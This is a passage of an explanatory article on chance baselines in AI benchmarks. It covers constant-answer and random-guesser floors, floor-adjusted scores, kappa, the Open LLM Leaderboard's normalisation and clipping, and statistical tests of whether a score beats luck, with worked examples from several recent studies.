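| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 → 43.8 | 39.2 → 60.6 | 73.0 → 70.2 | 65.0 → 58.4 | 60.8 → 54.1 |

*ReVSI* lists the baseline's average as 34.0 before the rebuild and 31.4 after, which understates the improvement. The 34.0 is the doubtful figure from the original, and it includes the task that the rebuild dropped. On the tasks that both versions share, the floor fell by almost six points.

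On the original counting questions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored below the constant, while Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B beat it by about 12 points. On the new questions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro beat the constant's 52.2, and every open-source model in the comparison scores below it, including those trained specially for spatial reasoning. Some of this reversal comes from correcting the many wrong counts in the original annotations, so the change in the floor can't explain all of it. The baseline also assumes the full video, while most of the models saw a sample of frames, for which the correct count can differ.

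A further test in *ReVSI* shows that some models do behave like a constant dummy. One version of the test removed every frame showing the object in question, so the right count was always 0, and another made the whole video black. *ReVSI* scored both by exact match, because a relative error can't be computed when the true answer is 0. On the black videos, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 0 every time, but InternVL3.5-38B was right on only 1.2% of them. The InternVL models consistently answered 2, and always answering 2 would have earned 62 points on the original benchmark.

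The same experiment shows that the baseline for object size is too low, so comparing models against it overstates how much they get from the videos. InternVL3.5-38B scored 70.2 on object size with the real videos and still scored 48.6 with only black frames. A model can therefore use knowledge of how large household objects usually are to score far above the 17.4 from answering with a single constant. Qwen3-VL-32B, however, scored only 0.3 on the black frames.

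Absolute distance is the only numeric task whose floor rose, from 32.0 to 40.1, even though the rebuild made the distances more varied. The scoring rule is probably responsible, because it is more lenient at long range. An error of half a metre earns nothing when the true distance is 1 metre but 0.8 when it is 5 metres. *ReVSI* uses this leniency to explain why most models scored higher on the new distance questions, and it should help a constant guess in the same way. GPT-5.2's score rose by 8.1 points, as much as the floor did, so it remained 1.4 points above the floor. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the floor grew from 6.3 points to 14.6.

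### When the answer is a range

In some tests, the answer is an interval that should contain the true value. In *Large Language Models are Algorithmically Blind*, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) asked eight language models to predict how well four causal discovery algorithms would perform on 13 datasets. These algorithms use data to work out which variables influence which others. For each algorithm and dataset, each model gave ranges for precision, recall, F1 and the number of errors in the resulting graph. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on each dataset and checked whether each range contained the average result.

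Random ranges contained the answer 36.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.4%, and the other seven models between 5.8% and 15.4%. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the models do worse than random guessing.

The fairness of the comparison depends on how wide the random ranges were. Venkatesh and colleagues say only that they drew the ranges uniformly within the valid values of each metric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest way to do this is to draw two numbers independently and use them as the ends. The range then contains a true value x with probability 2x(1 − x), the chance that one end falls below x and the other above it. That is 50% for a true value of 0.5 and 18% for 0.9. The algorithms' mean precision was between 0.30 and 0.34, where the formula gives 42% to 45%, and the highest mean recall was 0.87, where it gives 23%. An overall figure of 36.5% fits this method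 well.

Ranges drawn this way cover a third of the scale on average, but the models gave narrower ones. For the two datasets that Venkatesh and colleagues report in full, the models' ranges for precision, recall and F1 average 0.18 in width. A range of that width placed at random on the scale would contain a true value near the middle about 22% of the time and one near either end less often. A floor of around 20% is therefore a fairer comparison, although it rests on only two datasets. All seven models still score below it, but the best, GPT-5.2 at 15.4%, falls short by about five points instead of 21.

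A larger problem is that coverage doesn't penalize wide ranges. A dummy that always answered "between 0 and 1" for precision, recall and F1, and gave the full range of possible error counts, would score 100%. Coverage can therefore rank guessers only when their ranges are about equally wide, or when it is combined with a penalty for width.

The models' predictions were poor even without comparing them to the random baseline. One of the three prompts asked for ranges that capture 95% of typical outcomes, and such a range should nearly always contain the average. Averaged over the three prompts, the models' ranges contained it 15.9% of the time. The models also tended to overestimate performance. On a small standard dataset called Asia, the algorithm PC had an average F1 of 0.588, while the models' average range was 0.664 to 0.831, and none of the eight ranges contained the true figure. Random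 ranges don't have this bias towards optimism, so they can beat the predictions of a model trained on text about the algorithm.

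## What changes when the floor is subtracted from a score?

Part of any raw score is what a dummy model would have earned on the same test. The floor-adjusted score takes that part away and rescales the rest:

floor-adjusted score = (raw score − floor) / (maximum score − floor)

Subtracting the dummy's score and dividing by the points available above it gives the dummy 0 and a perfect model 1, or 100%. On the made-up test of 100 items, a model with 52 points is 22 above the uniform guesser's 30, out of a possible 70, so its adjusted score is 31%. It is 9 above the 43 that constant answers earn, out of a possible 57, so its adjusted score is 16% against that baseline.

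| Raw score | Adjusted for the uniform floor (30) | Adjusted for the constant-answer floor (43) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0% | −23% |
| 41 | 16% | −4% |
| 52 | 31% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Claims that one model is, say, twice as good as another depend heavily on which floor is subtracted, if any. A model that scores 52 points has 27% more than a model that scores 41. After the uniform adjustment, it has exactly twice as many points. After the constant-answer adjustment, the ratio is meaningless because the weaker model's score is below zero.

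### The old examination rule

Examiners used the same adjustment on people long before anyone tested language models. Frary (1988), in the *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the traditional rule as the number of right answers minus a fraction of the wrong ones:

score = R − W/(k − 1)

The corrected score is R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number right, W the number wrong and k the number of options per item. With four options, a blind guesser gets about one item right for every three wrong, so subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer cancels, on average, the points gained by guessing.

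If the test taker answers all N items, then W = N − R, and the rule gives (kR − N)/(k − 1). Dividing by N turns it into a share of the maximum:

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This is the floor-adjusted score with the uniform guesser as the dummy.

The examination rule and the floor adjustment give different scores when someone leaves items blank. In Frary's example, a student taking a test of 50 five-option items gets 25 right and 12 wrong and omits 13. The examination rule deducts 3 points for the wrong answers, which leaves 22, or 44%. Most benchmarks count a missing answer as wrong, so the student's accuracy would be 50% and the floor-adjusted score 37.5%. Blind guesses on the 13 omitted items would, on average, have raised the adjusted score to 44%. MMLU-Pro's scorer makes such a guess for the model by filling in a random option when a reply is empty.

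### What the rule assumes

If a test taker knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses evenly among all k options on the rest, their expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Putting that into the formula gives s, so the adjusted score then estimates the share of answers the person knows.

Test theorists have long doubted this assumption. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls it "usually totally implausible". The most obvious problem is partial knowledge. Frary describes a student who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong option on each. If the student guesses among the other three, they will get 5 right and 10 wrong on average, which leaves 1⅔ points after the deduction. If they could rule out two wrong options on each item, they would average 5 points, a third of the maximum.

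A student who is sure that the right answer is wrong will never pick it, and so does worse than a blind guesser. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) shows that, under six different ways of answering and scoring, a misinformed student's expected score on an item is always lower than that of a student who knows nothing.

Three quite different models can therefore get the same result on four-option items:

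| What the model can do | Expected raw score | Expected adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest evenly | 50% | 33% |
| Knows no answers but always rules out two wrong options | 50% | 33% |
| Knows 40%, firmly believes a wrong answer on 20%, guesses the rest evenly | 50% | 33% |

Only the first answers 33% of the questions without guessing. Frary therefore considers the traditional name, "correction for guessing", a misnomer, and warns against reading the result as what someone would have scored on a fill-in-the-blank test.

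If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, favouring one position doesn't change a guesser's expected score. The habit distorts the adjusted score only when the answer key is uneven too, or when the model's favourite position happens to be right more often on the items it doesn't know. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists such habits among the things that weaken the mathematical model, and language models have them. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *MUSEBENCH*, looked at how 28 models answered 1,407 questions with five or more options. The models chose the first option 30.9% of the time, though it was correct on only 15.9% of the questions.

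Lord proposed a different assumption, under which the examination rule is clearly better than counting right answers. In the version Frary summarises, from a later article by Lord, the rule gives better estimates of ability if people leave blank exactly the items on which they would otherwise have guessed at random. The advantage comes from the blanks, which avoid the noise that random guesses add. If nobody leaves an item blank, the adjusted score is just the raw score on another scale.

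Language models often answer even when they are allowed to abstain. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 31 models multiple-choice questions under the examination rule, told them about the penalty and let them decline to answer. GPT models rarely declined, while Cohere's Command-R+ often did. The ranking by penalized score correlated highly with the ranking by plain accuracy, as expected from the arithmetic when most models answer nearly every question.

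### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of how well two annotators agree beyond chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). If one "annotator" is the model and the other is the answer key, observed agreement is the model's accuracy, and expected agreement is the floor that Chen and colleagues computed from the model's own answer frequencies. Kappa is therefore the floor-adjusted score when the dummy gives the model's own answers in shuffled order.

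Suppose a model answers Yes to 36 of the made-up test's 40 Yes/No items and gets 26 right. Uniform guessing earns 20 points on average, and always answering Yes earns 26. The model's adjusted score is therefore 30% with uniform guessing as the floor and 0% with always answering Yes as the floor. Kappa uses a third floor, the 24.8 points expected from answering Yes to 36 items chosen at random and No to the other 4, which gives the model 1.2/15.2, or 8%.

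In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) asked four language models to label 263 comments that people had written while looking for security flaws in code. They chose kappa, which corrects for chance, because they expected accuracy to mislead. Each of nine labels either applied to a comment or didn't, and useful labels of this kind apply to only a minority of comments. If a label fits one comment in ten, a program that attaches it to a random tenth of the comments is right 82% of the time. The models' accuracy was over 75% and their kappa was about half that, which corresponds to a floor of around 60%.

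Kappa can reverse a ranking even on a single test, because each model has its own floor. On the same 40 items, a model that always answers Yes gets 26 right and has a kappa of 0. A model that answers Yes 20 times and gets 24 right has a floor of 20 and a kappa of 20%. This reversal is useful for finding out whether a model responds to the questions, but it may surprise leaderboard readers, who will see a model with fewer right answers ranked higher.

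### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Subtracting the floor can't change the ranking on a single test if the floor is the same for every model, because the adjustment takes the same amount off each score and then divides every result by the same number. The ranking can change when scores are averaged across tests with different floors. The best-known case is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face launched in June 2024 to rank models with downloadable weights.

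Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* introduced six new benchmarks and a new way to average them. The leaderboard set each benchmark's random baseline to 0 and its maximum to 100 before taking the mean. According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, it showed these normalised scores by default, with the raw scores available as extra columns. The baseline is 0 for IFEval (following instructions) and MATH (competition problems), which require free-form replies. For the others, it is one divided by the number of options. If a benchmark contains different tasks, as the reasoning test MuSR does, each task has its own baseline.

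| Benchmark or task | Lower bound | Adjusted points per raw point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval, MATH | 0% | 1.00 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 1.11 |
| MuSR, object placement | 20% | 1.25 |
| GPQA | 25% | 1.33 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 33.3% | 1.50 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 50% | 2.00 |

Normalisation changed which tests looked hardest. By raw averages, they were MATH and MMLU-Pro. After normalisation, they were MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which most models of the time scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The normalised scores are more informative because a raw 30% on GPQA is a much weaker result than a raw 30% on MMLU-Pro.

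Other differences only look larger because the scores are rescaled after the floor is subtracted. Hugging Face remarked that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had lost 15 points on GPQA compared with its version before instruction tuning, scoring 4.92 instead of 19.67. In raw accuracy that is about 29% against 40%, a gap of 11 points. The gap grew to 15 because it was divided by 0.75, the range above GPQA's 25% guessing floor.

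The same division is what can change an overall ranking. When two models are compared on an average, the floors themselves cancel out, because both models have the same amounts subtracted. Only the last column of the table matters: a point on a two-option task now counts twice as much as a point on a free-form one. Take a free-form test and a two-option test, and two invented models:

| | Free-form | Two-option | Raw average | Adjusted average |
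| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model C | 30 | 60 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Model D | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 22.5 |

Model D leads on the raw average and model C on the adjusted one. The adjusted ranking is defensible because D does no better than chance on the two-option test, while C's 60% means that it can answer a fifth of the questions, assuming it guesses at random on the rest. However, the adjustment gives the most weight to the test with the noisiest scores.

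Hugging Face illustrated the effect with a different pair. Model A scores 0 on a free-form test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. The normalisation formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into −20, which widens A's lead to 2 against −5. Hugging Face puts B ahead after normalisation, with 5 points to A's "almost 0", but only because the leaderboard replaced negative scores with 0.

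### Clipping

In *Raw results to normalized results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, Ilyasch2 had tried and failed to recover the published MuSR scores from the raw ones. A maintainer explained that the leaderboard adjusts each task separately, replaces any result below the lower bound with 0, and only then averages the tasks.

Hugging Face treats model B's 40 as a 0 because it is "an unlucky random score". Clipping scores at 0 sensibly avoids ranking guessers by their bad luck, but it still rewards their good luck. A pure guesser on 250 four-option items averages 25%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, or 3.7 after adjustment. About half the time it scores below 25% and gets 0, and the rest of the time it keeps its lucky points. When the lower half of a bell curve centred on 0 is set to 0, the average rises to about 0.4 standard deviations, so the guesser's expected score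 is about 1.5 points instead of 0.

Adding more tasks doesn't remove this effect, because each task's score is clipped at zero before the scores are averaged. With 250 items in each of MuSR's three tasks, a guesser's expected score is about 2.5 points on the murder mysteries, 1.3 on object placement and 1.8 on team allocation, for an average of 1.9. If the leaderboard had averaged first and clipped afterwards, good and bad luck would have partly cancelled, and the expected score would be 1.1. With 20 tasks of 250 four-option questions each, the expected score would be 1.5 if clipped first and 0.3 if averaged first.

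For a single model the effect can be much larger. A maintainer's sample calculation in *How the scores are calculated* uses MuSR accuracies of 52.8% on murder mysteries, 30.1% on object placement and 22.0% on team allocation. The adjusted scores are 5.6, 12.6 and −17.0, which average to 0.4. Clipping the −17.0 to zero raises the average to 6.1, which would move this model ahead of one that scored 4 on all three tasks. Hugging Face noted at the launch that few models beat random performance on MuSR, so clipping mattered most on this benchmark.

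Clipping negative scores to 0 also hides results that are too low to be bad luck. If a model gets 5% on a long four-option test, either it is systematically wrong or the scoring program is misreading its replies, and someone should look into it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, kept negative values when they tested whether ten models agree with their own earlier output. In one test, a model produces something that is not an example of a concept and later has to judge whether it is one. Mistral Large's chance-adjusted agreement on this test was −0.44, with a standard error of 0.18. If the chance level of this yes-or-no judgement is 1/2, the model's judgement matched its earlier output only about 28% of the time. Clipping the score to 0 would make the model look as if it were guessing.

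### When items have different numbers of options

The leaderboard's lower bounds also assumed that every item in a task has the same number of options. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt pointed out that the object placement questions have between two and five. A maintainer confirmed that the leaderboard used 1/5 for all of them and said they might make it more precise in future. For MMLU-Pro, where 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, the maintainers told ekurtic they had chosen the ten-option floor as a practical way to keep things consistent.

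In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, schnell18 was puzzled to get 18.61 on MMLU-Pro for the small model Llama-2-7b when the leaderboard had 9.57. schnell18's code used a lower bound of 0 for this benchmark, so it returned the raw score, while the leaderboard's figure is (18.61 − 10)/90 as a percentage. The option counts allow a floor between 10.8% and 11.5%, which would give the model between 8.0 and 8.8. The ten-option assumption therefore added roughly a point to a weak model's MMLU-Pro score and a sixth of that to its overall average. For a model with a raw score of 90, the difference is at most 0.2 points. Correcting the single floor could hardly have changed the leaderboard's order, since each raw MMLU-Pro point would have added at most 1.13 normalized points instead of 1.11.

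ekurtic proposed a more thorough repair: group the questions by number of options, adjust each group for its own chance level, and average the groups. Taken literally, this would create a new problem. MMLU-Pro's questions have anywhere from three to ten options, which makes eight groups, and the ten-option group would get an eighth of the weight despite holding 83% of the questions. When another user asked about this, ekurtic preferred to give every question the same weight. The maintainers liked the idea and invited a contribution, but the code that did the normalising was private at the time, and they eventually closed the discussion for inactivity. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

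Fan and colleagues use the equal-weight version in MuseBench, a test of whether models understand artistic choices in film, visual art, stage performance and games. Its single-answer questions have between four and eight options. For a question with K options, the chance-adjusted score is

(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 and a wrong one −1/(K − 1), and the final score is the plain average over all the questions. Frary gives the same rule for examinations with varying numbers of options. Fan and colleagues keep negative averages, and their random guesser comes out at 0.02%, as close to zero as one could ask.

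Adjusting item by item isn't the same as subtracting one floor from the total. On the made-up test, take two models that both score 52:

| | Yes/No right (of 40) | Four-option right (of 40) | Numeric right (of 20) | One floor for the total | Item by item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 32 | 16 | 4 | 31% | 36% |
| Second model | 24 | 18 | 10 | 31% | 29% |

A wrong answer loses a full point on a Yes/No item, a third of a point on a four-option item and practically nothing on a numeric one, so turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2 points, 1⅓ points and 1 point respectively. The item-by-item method thus gives the most weight to the items that are easiest to guess. This counterintuitive weighting follows from the know-or-guess assumption. A guesser gets half the Yes/No items right anyway, so each correct answer above that half represents two items that the model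 knows.

This also means the ranking on a single test can change after all. Suppose model A gets eight four-option MuseBench questions right that model B misses, and model B gets nine eight-option questions right that model A misses. Model B has one more right answer, but it gains only 9 × 8/7, or 10.3 points, from its nine questions, while model A gains 8 × 4/3, or 10.7, from its eight.

If models either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, the item-by-item average would be the better estimate of how much they know. But it is also noisier. For a pure guesser, the adjusted score on one item with K options has a variance of 1/(K − 1), so a Yes/No item contributes nine times as much variance as a ten-option item. When a benchmark mixes such different formats, it is better to report their scores separately.

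MuseBench's overall accuracy combines, without adjusting for chance, single-answer questions and questions with two to four correct answers, which count only if the model selects the complete set. Random guessing scores 13.55% overall, and a video model called TimeChat scores only slightly higher, at 14.42%. But TimeChat's chance-adjusted score on the single-answer questions is 7.79%, clearly above zero, while it gets only 0.34% of the multiple-answer questions right, against 6.04% for random guessing. It probably failed to follow the format on the multiple-answer questions, since a model that always picks one option can never get them right, however much it understands. Averaging this failure with the small success on single-answer questions produces an overall score that looks like guessing.

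### GRIP

Subtracting a constant-answer floor is a stricter adjustment, and it raises the question of where the constants come from. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIP, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures in 34 domains, such as gear trains, mirrors and stacks of blocks. Each picture comes with five questions, meant to progress from direct observation to reasoning about a change in the scene. For a stack of blocks, the first question asks how many blocks there are. The fourth asks whether the stack will tip over and, if so, at which joint. The fifth asks whether it would be stable without the top block.

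The 34 domains and five questions make 170 cells. Jawaid and colleagues find the most frequent correct answer in each cell, use its share as the floor for that cell, and average the adjusted scores. The ten models they reached through an online service had raw scores from 41.3% to 68.9%. Adjusted scores ranged from 4.8% to 50.7%, and the models stayed in the same order.

Most of the increase in spread comes from rescaling the scores, though they present it as evidence that the benchmark separates models better than raw accuracy suggests. The constant answers average 34.2% for these models. Subtracting that single floor from every score, then rescaling so that a perfect score remains 100%, would already widen the range from 27.6 points to 41.9. Random error grows by the same factor, so the gaps are no easier to distinguish from chance. Only the remaining 4 points, up to the reported 45.9,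 depend on how each model's right answers are distributed among the cells. The weakest model, Inkling, would score 10.8% with the single floor but scores 4.8% with a separate floor for each cell, which suggests that it does relatively badly where one answer dominates the key.

All sixteen models in the study, including six that the researchers ran themselves, have a higher raw score on the fifth question, which involves imagining a change, than on the fourth, which involves analysing the scene as it stands. But the fifth question is often easier to guess because it has fewer possible answers. For the stack of blocks there are only two. Across all domains, a constant answer averages 41.4% on the fifth question, compared with 27.5% on the fourth. Jawaid and colleagues report that, after adjustment, only three of the ten online models score higher on the fifth question.

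The adjusted figures below use the average floor for each question instead of each cell's own floor, so they differ somewhat from the published figures.

| | Question 4, raw | Question 5, raw | Question 4, adjusted | Question 5, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant answers | 27.5 | 41.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.4 | 67.3 | 34.3 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.3 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 41.0 |
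| Grok 4.6 | 38.8 | 57.6 | 15.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9 | 48.3 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.7 | 47.4 | 14.1 | 10.2 |
| Inkling | 27.1 | 37.1 | −0.6 | −7.3 |

The top three clearly improve either way. GPT-5.6 Sol is borderline, since it declines in the published cell-by-cell analysis but rises by 0.2 points here. The published count leaves out the six models the researchers ran themselves. All six decline with those models' own average floors of 23.5% and 41.9%.

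The floors are uncertain. Each online model answered 8,500 questions, only 50 per cell, and the constant answers that set the floors are chosen using those same 50 items, which inflates the floors. In a cell where Yes and No are equally likely, the better constant will score 55.6% on average instead of 50%, and a coin-flipper's adjusted score will average about −14%. Adjusted scores are also more sensitive to single items in cells where one answer dominates. If the constant earns 80%, one item is worth 2 raw points in that cell but 10 adjusted points.

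GRIP's six other models provide a check on this. They answered 252,500 questions each, or nearly 1,500 per cell, so small-sample bias barely affects their constants. Their floors average 32.7%, which is 1.5 points lower than for the online models. The largest difference is on the fourth question, where the floor drops from 27.5% to 23.5%. The two groups answered different samples of items, but small-sample bias would produce a difference in this direction. With the floors from the larger sample, GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 16.2% on the fourth question to 11.0% on the fifth, and the top three models still improve. The finding that only three models improve therefore holds with floors that are more reliable than the published ones.

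Jawaid and colleagues also suggest that the weaker models owe part of their raw accuracy to favouring frequent answers. Four of the ten models score within 13 points of the constant baseline, but a model can reach that level by understanding some pictures and failing on others, without favouring any answer. To tell these explanations apart, we would need kappa, which takes into account how often each model gives each answer in each cell.

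## When does a score differ from the floor by more than luck?

The floor is an average, and a guesser can score well above or below it on a single run. A uniform guesser on 100 four-option items gets 25 right on average, but it may get 21 on one run and 30 on the next. To judge a model's score, you need to know how widely the guesser's scores vary.

If a guesser has the same chance p of being right on each of n items and guesses each one separately, its number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The mean is np, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

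√(np(1 − p))

On 100 four-option items, a pure guesser's score has a standard deviation of √18.75, or 4.3. A score of 30 is 1.2 standard deviations above the floor of 25, and a guesser gets 30 or more about 15% of the time. A guesser gets 33 or more 4.5% of the time, so 33 is the lowest score that meets the customary 5% limit. On 1,000 items, the standard deviation shrinks to 1.4 percentage points, and a guesser reaches 30% about once in 5,000 runs.

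*CGBench* (2025), a clinical genetics benchmark, gives the same formula as a share of the items, √(p(1 − p)/n). One of its tasks has 242 items with two possible answers, so the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 3.2 percentage points. A score of 55% would be less than two standard deviations above chance.

When items have different chances p of being guessed correctly, the variance of the guesser's total score is the sum of p(1 − p) over all items. On the made-up test of 100 items, the Yes/No items contribute 10 and the four-option items 7.5, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A model with 41 points is 2.6 standard deviations above the uniform guesser's expected score of 30, which is unlikely to be luck.

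Comparing the same model with the constant dummy's score of 43 takes a different calculation, because the dummy gets 43 every time it takes this test. The luck is in which items the designer happened to write. Only items that exactly one of the two gets right affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the model alone gets 22 items right and the dummy alone gets 24. The two-point difference then has a standard deviation of about √46, or 6.8, so it is too small to show which of them would do better on new items.

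When a scoring rule is too complicated for a formula, the designers can run the dummy many times instead. Fernandez and colleagues scored all 100 sessions of their Random Agent with the same code as the models' sessions. An earlier round had shown that random key presses passed four of the checks for human-like behaviour too easily, so the team tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. Ten sessions per task are enough to estimate the average score fairly well, but not how often a guesser gets very lucky. More sessions would improve both estimates, but they wouldn't make a single guesser's score less variable.

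The n in the formula is the number of separate guesses, which can be much smaller than the number of replies. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* reports scores of 21.94% and 31.01% for two small models on multiple-choice questions, and treats neither as significantly above guessing. Each question was asked five times. A model will probably repeat a wrong guess, so counting its five replies as five separate guesses would underestimate how far luck can move the score.

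### The best of several tries

Researchers often try many prompts on the same items and report the highest score. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Gregory Yauney and David Mimno argue that the best score from t prompts should be compared with the best score from t random guessers, which they call the maximum random baseline.

If ten guessers each answer 100 four-option items, each has an 85% chance of getting at most 29 right. The chance that all ten do is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so there is about an 80% chance that the best of them gets 30 or more.

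The general calculation follows the same steps. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k items right. The best of t guessers gets at most k only if every one of them does, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best score is exactly k is therefore

F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Multiplying each k by this probability, adding up the results and dividing by n gives the maximum random baseline. For 100 four-option items, the formula gives these values:

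| Guessers tried | Expected best score | Chance that the best gets 30 or more | Lowest score with less than a 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25.0 | 15% | 33 |
| 10 | 31.8 | 80% | 38 |
| 200 | 37.4 | almost 100% | 42 |

On a test of 100 two-option items, the baseline for ten tries is 57.5% instead of 50%, because that is the average best score among ten random guessers. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 tries to raise the baseline that high. This baseline is one guesser's score on the whole test, unlike pass@k, which credits every item that at least one attempt gets right.

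Yauney and Mimno tested how much this matters with six language models of about seven billion parameters each, compressed to make the tasks harder. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied reasoning and knowledge tests, with at most 200 items per task. The prompts contained one, two or four solved examples, giving 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples. For nearly every combination, they tried 200 choices of examples and kept the best score. That score beat the ordinary floor in 255 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it fell short of the maximum random baseline. Without compression, the share was 15.8%.

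Four of the 16 tasks account for 44 of the 56 cases. Two of the four had the full 200 items, so small tests are only part of the explanation. The models were also barely better than guessing on these tasks. The two baselines never disagreed on the smallest task, which had 32 items.

Luck could still explain some of the remaining 199 results. The baseline is the average score of the best of t guessers, and the best guesser beats that average about half the time. A stricter check uses 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ, the probability that the best guesser scores at least k, the observed score. The last column of the table applies a 5% limit to this probability.

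The correction matters less when models are strong or few prompts are tried. Yauney and Mimno reanalysed results that two other teams had published. Where those teams had tried ten prompts, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results above the ordinary floor fell below the stronger one. With 320 prompt formats and 1,000 items per task, 9.8% did.

If researchers choose a prompt on one set of items and then test it once on another, the ordinary floor applies to the second score, because nobody selected that score for being high. Yauney and Mimno checked whether their maximum baseline could predict if the second score would beat chance. They repeatedly split each task, using three quarters of the items to choose the prompt and the rest to test it. Chosen prompts that passed the maximum baseline beat chance on the remaining items 92% of the time, compared with 81% for those that passed the ordinary floor. But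 the maximum baseline also rejected 21% of the prompts that went on to beat chance, while the ordinary floor rejected 2%. Overall, the ordinary floor gave slightly more correct predictions, 82% against 79%. The maximum baseline is better for researchers who mainly want to avoid prompts that only appear to beat chance.

The formula also assumes that the guessers are independent, but different prompts for one model often produce many of the same answers. If 200 prompts all produced identical answers, they would amount to one try, and comparing their score with the best score from 200 independent guessers would be far too harsh.

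Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, apply the same idea with a method that keeps this dependence, but they test whether the best of many prompts beats a starting prompt rather than a guesser. They resample the test items 4,000 times, using the same items for every prompt, and calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt. They then subtract that prompt's gain on the real test, so that no prompt has a true advantage, and record the largest adjusted gain in each resample. The average of these largest gains is what luck alone would give the best prompt.

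The score is the model's accuracy on whichever group of items it handles worst, so the calculation also includes luck in which group comes last. On a test of recognising toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 expected from luck alone. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected from luck, and luck would produce a gain that large only 1.4% of the time. Beating the average gain from luck isn't enough, however. On a third test, of toxic comments in six languages, the best gain of 3.4 points was well above the expected 1.9, but luck would produce a gain that large 13% of the time.

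All of these corrections require knowing how many prompts the researchers tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers, all from a 2023 conference, on prompting with solved examples. In three of them, the researchers said they had reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those three papers included the number of times the researchers had used the items.

### Models that favour one answer

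A score near the floor may come from a model that hardly varies its answer. Nayera Hasan, Jack Greff and Alvin Grissom II studied this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They gave 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but not that they certainly will be. Each question has a plain form ("Is it true that…?") and a negated form ("Is it false that…?"), which reverses the correct answer.

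The study reports a measure called "Floor", which is a model's score and not the expected score of a dummy. To calculate it, Hasan and colleagues average the accuracy on the two kinds of question where Yes is correct, do the same for the two where No is correct, and take the lower average. "Weaker-side accuracy" is a less confusing name. The table works it out for three models, in percent:

| | Correct answer | Qwen3:0.6B | Gemma3:270M | GPT-5.4-mini |
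| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid inference, plain question | Yes | 99.7 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Invalid inference, negated question | Yes | 87.8 | 51.2 | 23.9 |
| Valid inference, negated question | No | 16.0 | 36.9 | 71.0 |
| Invalid inference, plain question | No | 3.0 | 45.6 | 88.7 |
| Average where Yes is correct | | 93.8 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Average where No is correct | | 9.5 | 41.3 | 79.9 |
| Weaker-side accuracy | | 9.5 | 41.3 | 45.5 |
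| Mean of the two sides | | 51.6 | 49.4 | 62.7 |

A program that always gives the same answer has a weaker-side accuracy of 0%, and a coin-flipper has about 50%. Qwen3:0.6B has an overall accuracy of 54.8% but a weaker-side accuracy of 9.5%, because it usually answers Yes. Gemma3:270M has an overall accuracy of 50.0%, as a coin-flipper would. It gives both answers often, but its choice is almost unrelated to which one is correct.

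Only 9 of the 29 models exceed 50% on their weaker side, the lower of their scores on Yes items and No items. The best, Gemma4:31B, reaches 67.5%. A program that ignores the question and answers Yes with probability p gets p of the Yes items and 1 − p of the No items right. Its weaker side can't be above 50% on average, so the nine models must be using the question. But a model can use the question and still score below 50% on its weaker side, so Hasan and colleagues are too harsh when they summarise this result as only nine models exceeding random chance. The two sides of a program that ignores the question always average 50%, whatever p is. GPT-5.4-mini averages 62.7% despite its preference for No, and 18 of the 29 models average above 52%.

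Weaker-side accuracy is also more lenient than accuracy in the worst condition. If the measure were the lowest of the four rows, none of the 29 models would reach 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would come closest, at 49.1%.

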